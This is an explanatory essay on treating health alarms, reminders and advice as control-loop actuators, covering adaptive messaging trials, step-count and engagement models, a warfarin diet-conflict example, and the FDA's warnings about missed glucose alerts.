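# Health messages as control signals: how alarms, reminders and advice act on patients, and how language processing keeps them safe

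## Background: messages inside a feedback loop

Software that monitors patients at home usually acts on them through messages, such as an alarm when blood sugar falls or a text when a tablet is due. Some engineers call these messages *actuators*, their term for the part of an automatic system that changes something in the world, such as a valve or a motor. On this view, a wrong, conflicting or badly timed message is a system fault, like a stuck valve, so a program has to check what each message means before it goes out. The subject draws on control engineering, behavioural medicine and natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language.

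### The parts of a control loop

A control loop is a cycle in which a system measures a state, compares it with a goal, acts, and measures again. Automated insulin delivery is one example. People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, the hormone that moves glucose out of the blood, and injecting too much or too little can be dangerous. *Automated insulin delivery in older adults with type 1 diabetes* (Galeano, Catena Mobilia and colleagues, 2026) describes the equipment now on sale. A glucose monitor under the skin is the sensor. A dosing algorithm is the controller, the part that determines the next action. The pump is the actuator, and the patient's body is the plant, the engineering term for the thing under control.

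The loop commonly repeats every five minutes. The controller receives the latest reading, predicts glucose levels over the next 30 to 60 minutes, and compares the prediction with a target, which is between 87 and 180 mg/dL depending on the system and its settings. It then raises or lowers the flow of insulin, and the sensor detects the effect.

Engineers call the gap between measurement and goal the error. With a target of 120 mg/dL and a reading of 200, the error is 80. One long-established design, the proportional-integral-derivative controller, computes its output *u* from the error *e* like this:

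*u* = *K*ₚ*e* + *K*ᵢ∫*e* d*t* + *K*_d (d*e*/d*t*)

The first term responds to the present error, the second to the accumulated error, and the third to how fast the error is changing. The constants set each term's weight. Most newer pumps instead use model predictive control, in which the controller simulates the patient's glucose under different doses and picks the dose with the best forecast.

A disturbance is anything outside the system that pushes its state off course. For glucose the main one is food, and *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* describes meals as often unpredictable and unannounced. The sensor makes control harder still because it measures glucose in the fluid between cells, which lags behind glucose in the blood. According to *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery*, this lag matters most when glucose is changing fast, as it does after eating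 or during exercise. So nearly all pumps still require the user to type in the carbohydrate content of each meal, though one, the iLet Bionic Pancreas, needs only a rough description. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accordingly lists the patient among the parts of an artificial pancreas, along with the algorithm and the pump.

### Replacing the pump with a message

Suppose a person with diabetes wears the same glucose monitor, but the software has no pump to control and can only send messages to a phone, such as "Your glucose has run high after lunch this week. Try a short walk after you eat." The sensor is still the glucose monitor, perhaps with the phone's step counter added. The controller is the set of rules, or the model, that chose the message and when to send it. The message replaces the pump. The plant now includes the patient's behaviour as well as their body, because the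 walk can lower glucose only if the patient reads the text, decides to follow it and goes out. Rain or a two o'clock meeting could prevent the walk, so these are now disturbances too.

*Tutorial for Using Control Systems Engineering to Optimize Adaptive Mobile Health Interventions* (Hekler, Rivera and colleagues, 2018) maps the parts of a control system onto a walking programme called *Just Walk*. The goal is 10,000 steps a day, so a person who now walks 6,000 has an error of 4,000 steps. Each morning the programme can suggest a new step goal and offer points, exchangeable for gift cards, for reaching it. The weather is a disturbance. The calculation also includes stress and self-confidence, which are influences inside the person. Steps may depend on stress for one person and on the day of the week for another. A constraint keeps the suggested goal from jumping too far overnight, just as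 an insulin pump has a maximum dose. *Innovative methods for observing and changing complex health behaviors* draws the same comparison with thermostats and insulin pumps, and lists the timing, content and dosage of support as what a behavioural controller can adjust.

A stream of messages forms a closed loop only when the system receives information about what the patient did and uses it to choose the next message. A text sent at eight every morning, whether or not the patient has already taken the tablet, is open-loop control, like a boiler on a timer.

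Medical engineers had put people into control diagrams before. *Challenges and Research Directions in Medical Cyber–Physical Systems* (Lee, Sokolsky and colleagues, 2012) describes hospital care as a loop with caregivers as the controllers, devices as sensors and actuators, and patients as the plant. The actuators are machines that deliver therapy, such as infusion pumps and ventilators, and an alarm informs a clinician, who then uses the machine. *Modeling Opportunities in mHealth Cyber-Physical Systems* (Nilsen, Ertin and colleagues, 2017) goes further by giving a message the same place in the loop as a machine's action. In its example of a system for regulating medication, the system can respond to a due dose either by prompting the patient or by releasing the drug directly. The paper also criticises work on automated insulin delivery for leaving out eating, activity and sleep, and argues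 that a loop that ignores behaviour can never truly close and will be "leaky". The main objection to calling a message an actuator is that a patient, unlike a pump, may not do what the message says.

### The 2017 report

The general claim about words comes from a research agenda, *Research Opportunities and Visions for Smart and Pervasive Health* (Mynatt, Hager, Kumar, Lin, Patel, Stankovic and Wright, 2017). Published in June of that year, it sets out the results of a two-day workshop on technology for health in daily life. The Computing Community Consortium, a US body that helps computer scientists set research priorities, held the workshop in Washington in December 2016. The agenda's starting point is that much of health care happens outside the clinic. Managing diabetes, for example, depends on many daily decisions, and the disease cost the United States $245 billion a year by the figure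 the paper cites.

One example is a wearable system that tracks a diabetic patient's activity and glucose. The system sends the clinician a weekly summary, gives the patient hints and reminders through the day, and asks relatives for help when necessary. A worrying reading could trigger a phone call to a caregiver or an immediate change to an insulin pump.

Mynatt and colleagues expected several loops to run at once, at different speeds. Inner loops are fast and automatic. In their example, technology adjusts a prosthesis as the wearer uses it. In mid-tier loops, a person makes less frequent changes, as when a physician alters the settings of the prosthesis. Outer loops produce general knowledge, such as the likely outcomes of different types of prosthesis. In diabetes care, the pump's five-minute cycle is an inner loop, a doctor changing the glucose target at a clinic visit is part of a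 mid-tier loop, and research comparing treatments is an outer loop. Messages to patients fit awkwardly into this scheme because software can send them as fast as an inner loop runs, but a person still has to do what they recommend.

After describing the loops, they write that "Advice, alarm, and recommendations can be considered other forms of actuation". Because some interventions are text, they say, the control loop needs language processing that can interpret the text. They want this processing to keep conflicting and harmful advice away from the patient by personalising instructions, filtering text so that each person gets the right information, and correcting unsafe actions. They cover this in one sentence and a short paragraph, with no method or experiment. Their closing recommendations also warn that people who manage their own health with apps may act unsafely because of conflicts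 between treatments, including drug interactions.

They also raised two problems that go beyond language. The first is choosing the loop's goal. Pushing a patient hard may speed up rehabilitation but reduce comfort, and a coach who ignores the patient's values may lose the patient's attention. The second is dividing responsibility between the patient and the software. A decision that a patient handles well on an ordinary day may be too much during an episode of depression or when dementia symptoms are acute, so this division has to shift over time.

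### Alarms, reminders, instructions and advice

Here, *text intervention* means any worded message that a system sends to a patient to change what the patient does. Mynatt and colleagues mention alarms, reminders, instructions and advice without defining them. The four differ in urgency, in what triggers them, and in who decides on the action.

| Kind | Urgency | Trigger | Who decides on the action | Example |
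|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Minutes | A measurement crosses a limit | The person who receives it, on the spot | "Glucose 58 mg/dL and falling" |
| Reminder | Minutes to hours | The clock, or a missed step | A clinician or the patient, beforehand | "Time for your evening tablet" |
| Instruction | Set by the treatment plan | A prescription, test result or visit | A clinician | "Take one tablet every evening" |
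| Advice | Days or longer | A pattern in the data, or a publisher's schedule | The patient | "Eat more leafy greens" |

The categories of alarm, reminder and advice overlap. Mynatt and colleagues mention a pedometer that buzzes when its owner has sat too long. A measurement triggers it, as with an alarm, but no emergency follows if the owner delays getting up. An alarm may also go to someone other than the patient. Lee and colleagues wanted alarms to alert clinicians when a patient's state has deteriorated and to show which information is relevant to treatment, and they already thought simple thresholds too crude for that.

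Urgent messages also leave less time for checking. A low-glucose alarm cannot wait an hour for a pharmacist to review it, as a dietary tip can.

### Adaptive messages and how researchers test them

A *just-in-time adaptive intervention* is a programme that uses current data to decide whether and when to prompt a person, and with what message. Mynatt and colleagues used smoking to illustrate the need for such programmes. By their figures, 93% of unaided attempts to quit fail in the first week and 95% of lapses lead to relapse, so help has to arrive close to the moment of craving.

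*Missing data in microrandomized trials* describes the parts of such a programme with examples from a smoking study called MARS. A decision point occurs every two hours of the waking day. At each one, an if-then decision rule uses a tailoring variable, here the participant's own report of stress, to select a prompt for an easy coping strategy, a prompt for a more effortful one, or no prompt. The proximal outcome, which a prompt should change soon, is use of such strategies within the past hour. The distal outcome is seven days in a row without smoking by week 12. These terms come from behavioural science but map fairly well onto the control loop. The tailoring variable is a sensor reading, the decision rule is the controller, and the prompt is the actuator. A programme for type 2 diabetes in *Exploring the Acceptance of Just-in-Time Adaptive Lifestyle Support* has the same structure, with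 one or two short phone questionnaires a day and if-then rules that choose the text message.

To write good decision rules, researchers need to know what a single message does. An ordinary randomised trial is little help because it assigns each person only once, to a whole package. A *micro-randomised trial* randomises each person many times, at each moment when the system could send a message. *Designing m-Health interventions for precision mental health support* notes that a four-month study of a daily medication reminder would randomise each participant over 100 times. The trial in *Personalizing digital mental health* randomised participants every day for 60 days to a type of message (six kinds of coping skill, or no message) and to one of three time windows, then asked them to rate their mood three hours later. Researchers can then compare the average outcome at moments with one option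 and moments with another, within the same people.

Repetition also lets researchers see whether a message becomes less effective over time. The protocol in *Reminder Strategies to Improve Meal-Logging Adherence* randomly selects one of three reminder wordings at each mealtime and records whether the person logs a meal within two hours, so researchers can compare early weeks with late ones.

The program that writes or checks a message is now often a *language model*. Language models learn to predict the next word by training on very large amounts of text, which lets them draft messages, answer questions and classify passages. Researchers commonly score checking programs, whether language models or hand-written rules, by precision and recall. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are real, and *recall* is the share of real cases that the program flags. *F1* is their harmonic mean,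 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is low if either one is low.

*Detecting and Addressing Adverse Dependencies* reports that a baseline method for spotting contradictory health advice had a precision of 0.63, a recall of 0.21 and an F1 score of 0.31. Out of 100 real conflicts, such a method would find 21 and miss 79, while raising about 12 false flags. Its accuracy, the share of all its judgements that were right, was 60%, which doesn't show how many conflicts it misses. A safety check needs high recall to stop dangerous messages from reaching the patient, and high precision to avoid blocking good ones.

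### A patient with two apps

A person with diabetes who takes warfarin (brand name Coumadin), a drug that slows blood clotting, might have two health apps on one phone. The diet app recommends eating more leafy greens, while the medication app recommends keeping vitamin K intake steady from week to week. This example is adapted from *Preclude* (2017), a paper by Preum, Mondol, Stankovic and colleagues about an early program for detecting conflicts in health advice. In the paper's version, the medication app warns the user, more vaguely, to be careful about green leafy vegetables.

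Both messages come from reputable sources. The American Diabetes Association's *Food & Nutrition* page lists spinach, collards and kale among its "superstar" foods for diabetes, and Diabetes Food Hub's *5 Superfoods to Eat More of in 2019* tells readers to eat more of them. The NIH Office of Dietary Supplements' *Vitamin K* fact sheet explains that the body needs vitamin K to make clotting proteins and that warfarin works against the vitamin. Clinicians monitor this balance with a blood test, the international normalised ratio (INR), which rises as blood clots more slowly. According to University of Iowa Health Care's *What do I need to know about my diet?*, more vitamin K can lower the INR and raise the risk of a clot, while less can raise both the INR and the risk of bleeding.

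According to the NIH Office of Dietary Supplements, a cup of iceberg lettuce contains 14 micrograms of vitamin K, a cup of raw spinach 145, and half a cup of boiled collards 530. The adequate daily intake is 120 micrograms for men and 90 for women. One ordinary serving of spinach would probably have little effect on the INR. A patient who follows the diet app's advice and changes salads permanently could see a larger effect, because the doctor set the warfarin dose for the old diet.

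In control terms, this person is in two loops at once. In one, the diet app recommends food in response to glucose or weight. In the other, the INR test is the sensor, a clinician is the controller, and the warfarin dose is the actuator. The diet app's message is therefore a disturbance in the warfarin loop, and the app cannot detect the effect if it has no access to the INR or the prescription.

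Avoiding leafy greens would not solve the problem. *Potential Drug–Nutrient Interactions of 45 Vitamins, Minerals, Trace Elements* cites a study in which 68% of 317 patients reported advice to limit or avoid foods rich in vitamin K. The review does not consider this advice appropriate for people on warfarin, and it warns that avoiding leafy greens might cause a folate deficiency in as little as six months. A language model's sample answer in *MedAgent-R1* (2026), to a patient who takes warfarin and a daily multivitamin, also accepts the vitamin K in the tablet, provided the patient takes the same dose at the same time each day so that the doctor can set the warfarin to match.

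## Is a message really an actuator?

Mynatt and colleagues asserted that messages are a form of actuation without arguing for it. Written out, the argument has three premises:

1. The system sends the message because of something it has measured.
2. The message changes what the patient does, at least some of the time.
3. What the patient does changes what the system measures next.

If all three conditions hold, the message acts as an actuator, like a valve or a pump. The engineers conclude that checking the message belongs inside the control loop, alongside limits such as the maximum dose on an insulin pump.

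Health messages can need checking even when no loop exists, because a misprinted dose on a poster is dangerous too. The control view adds that the patient's state changes from one cycle to the next, so advice that was safe on Monday may be unsafe on Thursday, after a doctor has prescribed a new drug. A program therefore has to check each message against the patient's latest data just before sending it.

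An engineer might also quibble about which part is the actuator. In an insulin system, the controller sends an electrical command and the pump moves the insulin. By strict analogy, the message is the command and the patient who gets up and walks is the actuator. The published models work without this distinction. They represent the message as *u*, the usual symbol for an input the controller can choose, and estimate its effect.

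### Four hard cases

A calendar reminder has no sensor behind it, so premise 1 is false, but the reminder can still get a patient to take a tablet. A message can therefore act on a patient without being part of a closed loop. Without a sensor, however, mistakes last longer. If a doctor stops the drug and nobody updates the calendar, the reminder will keep appearing every evening until somebody notices.

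In the hospital loop that Lee, Sokolsky and colleagues described, the nurse is the controller. An alarm addressed to the nurse affects the patient only through the nurse, so it seems to be information rather than an action, though much depends on its wording. "Glucose 58 mg/dL and falling" lets the nurse choose what to do, and a checking program needs to verify the reading. If the message is "Give 15 grams of glucose now", the nurse only carries out a choice the software has made, so the program also needs to verify that the action is safe for this patient.

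A chatbot replies to questions, and only some questions contain anything like a measurement. "I've felt dizzy since I started the new tablets" describes the patient's state, but "Can I eat grapefruit?" does not. The patient usually supplies the goal as well, and the chatbot seldom learns what the patient did next. Here the patient is the controller and uses the chatbot as a reference book. If a developer connects the same chatbot to a glucose monitor and lets it start a conversation when readings drift upwards, all three premises can hold, and "Try a short walk" becomes a control action even though the chatbot could have used the same words before.

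A leaflet satisfies only premise 2. Hekler and colleagues list what a problem needs before control engineering can help: a state that changes over time, interventions that can affect it, frequent measurement of the outcome, and a target. They rule out rare events such as a yearly flu vaccination, and a leaflet fails for similar reasons. But its text can later become part of a control loop. The advice about leafy greens in the warfarin example is general guidance for people with diabetes. When a diet app sends it to someone because their glucose is high, the software has chosen an action for a patient whose prescriptions the original editors never saw.

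These cases support a narrower claim than the 2017 report makes. A message works as an actuator when software chooses the action and its timing for a particular patient, even if the loop stays open.

### A controller whose output is a text message

Bardakci, Hojjatinia and colleagues (2021), in *Model Predictive Control approach to adaptive messaging intervention for physical activity*, designed a controller of this kind. Their data came from a six-month study that used messages to encourage people to move more. For each person, they modelled the number of steps in a 15-minute period like this:

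*y*(*k*) = *a*₀ + Σ *a*ᵢ *y*(*k* − *i*) + ΣΣ *b*ᵢⱼ *u*ⱼ(*k* − *i*) + *w*(*k*)

Here *y*(*k*) is the step count in quarter-hour *k*. The input *u*ⱼ is 1 if the person received a message of type *j* in a given quarter-hour and 0 if not. The equation uses the steps and messages from the previous five quarter-hours, or 75 minutes. The noise term *w* covers everything else that makes a person walk more or less. The model has separate versions for weekdays and weekends.

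The paper lists one participant's weekday coefficients for three message types, which it numbers but does not describe. It does not report how many steps a single message adds in total, but this can be calculated from the coefficients. A message changes the step count directly over the next 75 minutes, and that change then affects later counts through the *a* coefficients. If the direct effect is *B* and the *a* coefficients sum to *A*, the total effect *S* satisfies *S* = *B* + *AS*, so *S* = *B* ÷ (1 − *A*). For this participant, *A* is 0.4345, so 1 − *A* is 0.5655.

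| Message type | Same quarter-hour | +15 min | +30 min | +45 min | +60 min | +75 min | Direct effect *B* | Total effect *S* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −20 | +34 | −9 | +10 | +9 | +4 | +27 | +47 |
| 2 | +2 | −5 | +6 | +26 | −2 | +20 | +47 | +83 |
| 3 | −14 | +14 | +26 | +33 | −18 | −62 | −21 | −37 |

These effects are small. The noise has a standard deviation of 269 steps per quarter-hour, more than three times the total effect of the best message. Type 3 appears to reduce walking, but the paper gives no margins of error for the coefficients, so even the direction of this effect is uncertain.

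The goal for this person was 6,016 steps between 9 a.m. and 7 p.m., 500 more than the usual 5,516. Six messages of type 2, the most the controller could send in a day, would add about 498 steps if their full effect arrived in time. But independent noise in each of the forty quarter-hours gives the daily total a standard deviation of at least 1,700 steps (269 × √40). Six such messages would therefore raise the chance of reaching the goal from roughly 40% to 50%. That could be worthwhile over a year, but nobody could tell on any given day whether the messages had worked.

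Bardakci and colleagues set several limits on the controller's planning, based on feedback from participants. The controller cannot send messages in two consecutive quarter-hours or exceed a daily maximum number of messages. Each message also has a weight, and the day's weights cannot add up to more than a set limit. The weight is higher in the morning, so that the controller does not use up its messages early, and at hours when the person tends to be active anyway.

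Every 15 minutes, the controller generates many random versions of the rest of the day and searches for the message schedule that gets the person to the goal in the largest share of them. It then carries out only the first action in that schedule, which may be to send nothing. When the next step count arrives, it plans again for the remaining time. This is model predictive control, the method used in most newer insulin pumps, except that the planning period shrinks as the evening approaches.

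Bardakci and colleagues tested the controller only in simulation. It sent four of its six messages on a day with little walking and three on a very active day. They suggest that it stopped when the goal had become almost unreachable on the first day and almost certain to be met on the second. This behaviour follows from the objective, which depends only on whether the goal is met, so 5,900 steps count the same as 2,000. A human coach would probably keep encouraging someone who was having a bad day.

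The simulation also left out premise 3. Its step counts came from a normal distribution with a fixed average and, as the paper describes the procedure, did not depend on the messages. The simulation therefore shows how the controller adjusts its schedule to new step counts, but it cannot show that the schedule makes anyone walk more.

One participant's coefficients are weak evidence about people in general. Lee, Hojjatinia and colleagues fitted the same form of equation to data from 45 inactive young adults in *Motivational Message Framing Effects on Physical Activity Dynamics* (2023). The participants received up to six messages a day at random times. Some messages described how exercise feels, some described its health benefits and prompted the reader to plan, and some were inspirational quotations that did not mention movement. On weekdays, the average total effect was 49 steps per message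 for the first two kinds and 52 for the quotations. Individual totals ranged from a loss of 170 steps to a gain of 609.

The result for the quotations casts some doubt on premise 2. If a Nelson Mandela quotation adds as many weekday steps as a suggestion to stand up, some of the effect may come from the interruption rather than the meaning of the words. Lee and colleagues could not determine the mechanism, and their sample was probably too small to detect modest differences between message types. Meaning still matters for safety, because a mistaken instruction could make someone skip a tablet, whereas a quotation about perseverance is unlikely to.

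### Modelling the patient's decision

The step equation averages over the patient's decision to follow or ignore a message. *A Model-based Approach for Glucose Control via Physical Activity* (2025) leaves the decision out altogether. Its controller recommends an amount of exercise, and the simulated patient does exactly that amount. Glucose eventually returns to 100 mg/dL with exercise, whereas without it the simulated diabetes becomes irreversible after about 100 days and glucose climbs to 600 mg/dL. The simulation is informative about exercise, but it assumes that patients follow advice as reliably as a pump carries out a command.

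Pulick, Carpenter and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions*, give the decision its own place in the mathematics. Their model follows a quantity called engagement, the patient's current capacity to go along with treatment:

*x*(*t* + 1) = *a x*(*t*) + *b u*(*t*) + *c d*(*t*) + noise

The variable *x* is engagement on day *t*. The input *u* is 1 if the system sends a prompt that day, and *d* is 1 if the patient does what the prompt recommends. The constant *a* sets how much of today's engagement lasts until tomorrow. The constant *b* is the effect of receiving a prompt, which is negative if prompts are a nuisance. The constant *c* is the effect of following one, which is positive if success builds a habit and negative if it tires the patient.

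The probability that the patient follows a prompt is σ(*x* + μ), where σ(*z*) = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. The constant μ reflects how easy the recommended action is for that patient.

Take a made-up patient with *a* = 0.9, *b* = −0.1, *c* = 0.05 and μ = 1. Engagement starts at zero, so the chance of following the first prompt is σ(1), or 0.73. Each prompt costs 0.1 of engagement, and following it earns back only half of that. If the system prompts every day, engagement falls for about a month and settles near −0.71, where adherence is about 0.57. With a prompt every other day, engagement partly recovers on the days off and adherence settles at about 0.66. (These averages ignore the noise.)

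In this example, daily prompting still produces more healthy behaviour over the first 30 days, with about 19 completed actions compared with 10 when prompts are sent on alternate days. Holding back is worthwhile only if low engagement does some further harm, such as leading the patient to delete the app. Pulick and colleagues allow for this with an optional penalty on low engagement. Whether holding back helps also depends on the patient. If *c* were 0.2 instead of 0.05, success would more than make up for the nuisance, and daily prompting would raise adherence to about 0.84.

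A real system would not have these constants in advance. UCB-BOLD, the algorithm Pulick and colleagues propose, estimates them from the patient's responses during treatment. It adds a bonus to options whose effects are still uncertain, so it tries them often enough to learn whether they are worthwhile. It also plans ahead, so it may send a motivating message that has no treatment value of its own but makes the patient more likely to follow a later recommendation.

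They tested UCB-BOLD on 100 synthetic patients over two simulated years, using data from a micro-randomised trial to make the patients realistic. In that trial, 16 office workers received hourly prompts to stand or walk. They measured *regret*, the value lost compared with a policy based on perfect knowledge of the patient, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is about as bad as choosing at random. Among the worst-served tenth of patients, average regret was 0.23 for UCB-BOLD and about 0.57 for the next-best method. Sending the same prompt every day did no better than chance for that group. In some settings, though, a simple policy worked well enough for up to about half of the patients, and planning ahead added little benefit.

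The algorithm has a considerable advantage in these scores because the simulated patients obey the same equation it assumes. Pulick and colleagues state that they did not use the office data to test the equation against alternatives. They also had to apply hourly behaviour to a daily schedule, and they assumed that the system can observe engagement directly, for instance through daily questionnaires. The study shows that planning around fatigue is possible and could matter a great deal for some patients, but it does not establish whether real patients tire and recover in this way.

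### Psychology as plumbing, and the YourMove trial

The engineer Daniel Rivera, the behavioural scientist Eric Hekler and their colleagues have tried to base the controller on social cognitive theory, an established theory of motivation. It is the psychologist Albert Bandura's account of how confidence, expectations, surroundings and behaviour influence one another. *Development of a Control-Oriented Model of Social Cognitive Theory* represents each psychological quantity as the level of fluid in a tank. Events such as encouragement or a success add fluid, which then drains out or flows into other tanks.

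The simplest tank follows the equation τ d*η*/d*t* = *γξ* − *η*. The level *η* could be a person's confidence about walking, which the theory calls self-efficacy. The inflow *ξ* could be encouragement, *γ* is how strongly the person responds to it, and τ is how slowly the level changes. Steady encouragement brings the level to *γξ*. If the encouragement stops and τ is five days, about 37% of the gain is left after five days. Several connected tanks can represent how success builds confidence, which makes further success more likely.

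The researchers built the fluid model from the theory and only later compared it with data from particular people. According to BioMed Central's *How can we measure health behavior theories mathematically?*, they reviewed Bandura's writings and earlier statistical research, then adjusted the model until its simulations matched the theory's predictions. If the theory is wrong about how someone's confidence changes from day to day, the model will be wrong too.

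The *Just Walk* programme provided data for such a comparison. Hekler and colleagues wanted daily goals that were "ambitious but doable". In their worked example, a goal under 4,500 steps is too easy to build the person's confidence, while a goal of 9,000 or more leads to frequent failure and lowers it. To find each person's range, they varied the suggested goal over 12 weeks between the person's usual step count and double that number. The pattern of goals repeated every 16 days. With a 14-day pattern, the first Monday of each cycle would always have had the same goal, and so would every other day in the cycle, which would have made the effect of the goal hard to separate from the effect of the day of the week.

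The resulting equations explained an average of 19% of the variation in 20 participants' daily steps, ranging from 6% to 46%. The team had set 13% as good enough for building a controller, and the equations for 16 people reached it. For 15 of the 20, a single model for the whole group would probably have included the wrong influences. But the equations were purely statistical, without any tanks, and the team was still testing whether the theory would improve the predictions.

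YourMove is the full-scale trial of the approach. *Optimizing and Testing an Individualized and Adaptive Physical Activity Digital Health Intervention* (Kim, Mansour-Assi and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan for 386 inactive adults aged 25 to 80. Everyone gets a smartwatch, weekly text messages and up to $50 for meeting step goals. In the comparison group, the daily goal and reward points stay fixed. In the other group, an initial experiment produces a model of each person, which a controller uses to adjust that person's goal and points every day. The main outcome is minutes of moderate to vigorous activity per week after 12 months.

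Data collection was due to end in August 2025, and the team expected results by early 2026. As of December 2026, no results appear to be public. Even a clear success would leave the cause in doubt, because the controller adjusts money as well as messages, and only the controller group gets Reflect, an online tool that lets people design their own exercise experiments.

### Objections

Unlike a pump, a patient has goals, and in that sense is a second controller. Someone who has taken the recommended walk may decide they have earned a dessert, or may mute the app during a family dinner. Engineered systems also often share space with people who have other plans. A thermostat can compensate when residents open windows, since it measures the temperature and turns up the heat. But if they opened the windows because they were too hot, the extra heat works against them. A health app can also work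 against its user. Kim and colleagues write that when a person responds less to suggested goals, the controller may increase the reward. This makes sense if the person is losing interest, but not if their knee hurts.

Control is also hard when the input's effect is weak and keeps changing. The step equations show how weak a message's effect can be, and *Characteristics of Tailored Text Messages Associated With Increased Physical Activity* shows how unstable it is. In that analysis of text messages to people in cardiac rehabilitation, messages increased activity in the short term, but no feature of the text or the patient consistently predicted who would respond across different periods and devices.

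Feedback can in principle deal with this uncertainty, provided the controller can detect the effect of its messages. A controller can correct itself by comparing its predictions with what happened, and an insulin pump also works on a body whose sensitivity changes. But when one message adds 50 or 80 steps and ordinary variation is several times larger, the controller may need weeks of data to detect that a message has stopped working, and by then the patient may have changed again.

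A weak average effect also gives little protection against a dangerous message. If only one patient in ten acts on a message that recommends a double dose, that patient still takes a double dose. Designers should therefore expect many patients to ignore a message when they estimate its benefit, but assume that the patient will do exactly what it says when they check its safety.

Premise 3 often fails because nobody measures what happened. Fang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Sensing and Intervention Paradigm*, reviewed 136 studies of technology meant to improve eating habits. Their definition of a closed loop also requires this measurement, but they included studies that covered only part of the cycle because most relevant publications concentrated on the feedback or intervention. Measurements can also mislead, since a step count of zero may mean that the patient stayed in the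 chair or that the watch was on its charger.

This objection shows that not every health app is a closed loop, but it does not make checking less important. An open-loop system doesn't observe the outcome, so it can't stop sending advice that is going wrong, and its only safeguard is to check each message before sending it.

### Does the vocabulary slight the patient?

The objection about autonomy is that control language likens the patient to a boiler. Ordinary advice gives people reasons they can weigh and reject. A controller instead selects whatever input moves a number towards a target, so the patient's agreement matters only because it affects the number.

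The published models give this worry some support. Bardakci and colleagues set the goal by adding 500 steps to the person's average. Pulick and colleagues model a refusal as *d* = 0, so a patient who forgot the walk, one who disliked the message and one who stayed at home with chest pain all produce the same zero. This is a safety problem as well as a moral one, because a considered refusal may contain information that the sensors missed.

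Defenders of the word "actuator" can point out that it describes what the software does and places the duty of care on whoever built it. An engineer who installs a valve has to show that it cannot open at the wrong moment, while someone who "provides information" may feel less responsible. Designers can also use control methods to respect the patient's time, as Bardakci and colleagues did by limiting the messages their controller sends. And patients can keep the power to disconnect the system. In *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning*, a 60-day trial of an algorithm that learns which prompts to send, participants could switch off notifications in the app's settings.

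It is better to let patients set the goal, and there is some evidence that this is nearly as effective as setting it for them. *Effectiveness of Step Goal Personalization Strategies on Physical Activity* compared users of a health app who chose a new step goal themselves with users who received one from an algorithm. About two to three months later, those who chose their own goal were walking 542 more steps a day, and those given a goal were walking 616 more. Both figures come from comparisons with similar users. People who kept their old goal gained 251. The difference between 542 and 616 was not statistically significant (*P* = 0.72), but the estimates are imprecise enough that the true difference could be several hundred steps in either direction.

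A trial among adults with diabetes and high blood pressure in urban India supports the same conclusion. J-PAL's *Exercise Incentives to Encourage Adults to Walk More in India* reports that participants who could choose a step target and its cash reward from a menu walked more than those whose programme was fixed, at no extra cost. Cash is a stronger inducement than a text message, so the result may not fully apply to messages. Both studies nevertheless suggest that a control loop can work with a target the patient has chosen. The mathematics requires a target but does not require the software company to choose it.

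### Rival descriptions

Some researchers who build these systems, including Pulick and colleagues, describe them as *decision support* rather than actuators. The software helps a clinician or provider decide which treatment to recommend, and "the patient chooses whether to adhere". On this description, a bad message is a bad recommendation, and the provider who relied on it shares the responsibility. The description fits less well when the software sends hundreds of messages that no clinician reads.

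Lee and colleagues' work on message framing belongs to a tradition that treats messages as *persuasion*. In this account, the way a message presents the benefits of exercise changes the reader's attitudes, which strengthens their intention to exercise and may lead them to take a walk. This explains why wording matters, which the variable *u* in a control equation does not. The account also provides terms for describing manipulation, a fault that engineers might overlook because a manipulative message can still be accurate, safe and effective. It is less useful for explaining how a reminder helps someone who already wants to take a tablet and has only forgotten.

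Another arrangement is *shared control*, in which the user and the system both act and both evaluate the result. Fang and colleagues describe the two as interacting agents who perceive and act on each other's states. Kim and colleagues took a similar approach when they designed Reflect. People pick a strategy, such as exercising at a certain time, try it for a week and decide for themselves whether it helped, which makes the person the "ultimate arbitrator". The controller in the same trial, YourMove, instead measures success by step counts, so the trial contains both arrangements. *Personalized mHealth*, an engineer's account of the project, uses the more traditional phrase "human in the loop".

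How a designer describes a message affects what they do about the patient who takes warfarin and uses two apps. Someone who thinks in terms of decision support would tell the patient or the clinic that leafy greens contain vitamin K and let them decide. A persuasion researcher would ask whether an enthusiastic message about superfoods had made the risk harder to notice. A designer who favours shared control might have the software ask the patient about current medicines and help them plan a diet that keeps vitamin K steady. An engineer who regards the message as an actuator would block it until a program had checked it against the prescription. All four approaches need software that recognises spinach, collards and "more leafy greens" as sources of vitamin K.

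## What alarms and reminders do to behaviour

In a control model, one or two constants stand for everything that happens between sending a message and seeing a change in the patient. In practice, the phone has to deliver the message, the patient has to notice it, understand it and act on it, and the action has to improve the patient's health. Some messages fail at each step, and the fractions that succeed multiply. If a hypothetical reminder reaches 95% of phones, and patients notice 80% of the reminders that arrive, understand 90% of those they notice and act on half of those they understand, then 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 34%, of the reminders sent lead to action.

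Even that figure overstates what the reminder achieves, because some of these patients would have acted without it. The effect of a message on behaviour is a difference:

effect = P(action with the message) − P(action without it)

A system that only logs what patients do after each message can estimate how likely they are to act when they get a message, but not how likely they are to act without one. Researchers need a randomised comparison to estimate both.

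### Alerts that never arrive

In a safety warning, the FDA (2025) described reports from people whose phones had not delivered alerts from glucose monitors, insulin pumps and automated insulin systems, or had delivered alerts they did not hear. According to the American Hospital Association's (2025) summary of the warning, some of these failures may have contributed to severely low or high blood sugar and to deaths.

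Users can miss a medical app's alerts for ordinary reasons. They may turn on "do not disturb" or a battery saver and forget to turn it off. The phone may put the app into "deep sleep" after a period without use, or install an operating system that the app does not yet support. New earphones or a car's audio system may change the volume. The FDA advises users to check their alert settings at least once a month, and again after an update or a new accessory. It also advises them to switch off automatic system updates until the device's manufacturer confirms that the app is compatible, although this can delay security fixes.

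In all these cases the sensor and the algorithm may be working perfectly. A fault in Dexcom's glucose apps was worse in one respect, because it hid the loss of the sensor. The FDA's *Continuous Glucose Monitor Apps Correction* explains that when the sensor's transmitter failed, the app stopped reporting glucose but did not send its "Sensor Failed" alert, so users would find out only if they looked at the screen. In July 2025, Dexcom told customers to update the app. The FDA put the correction in its most serious class, although it had no reports of injuries.

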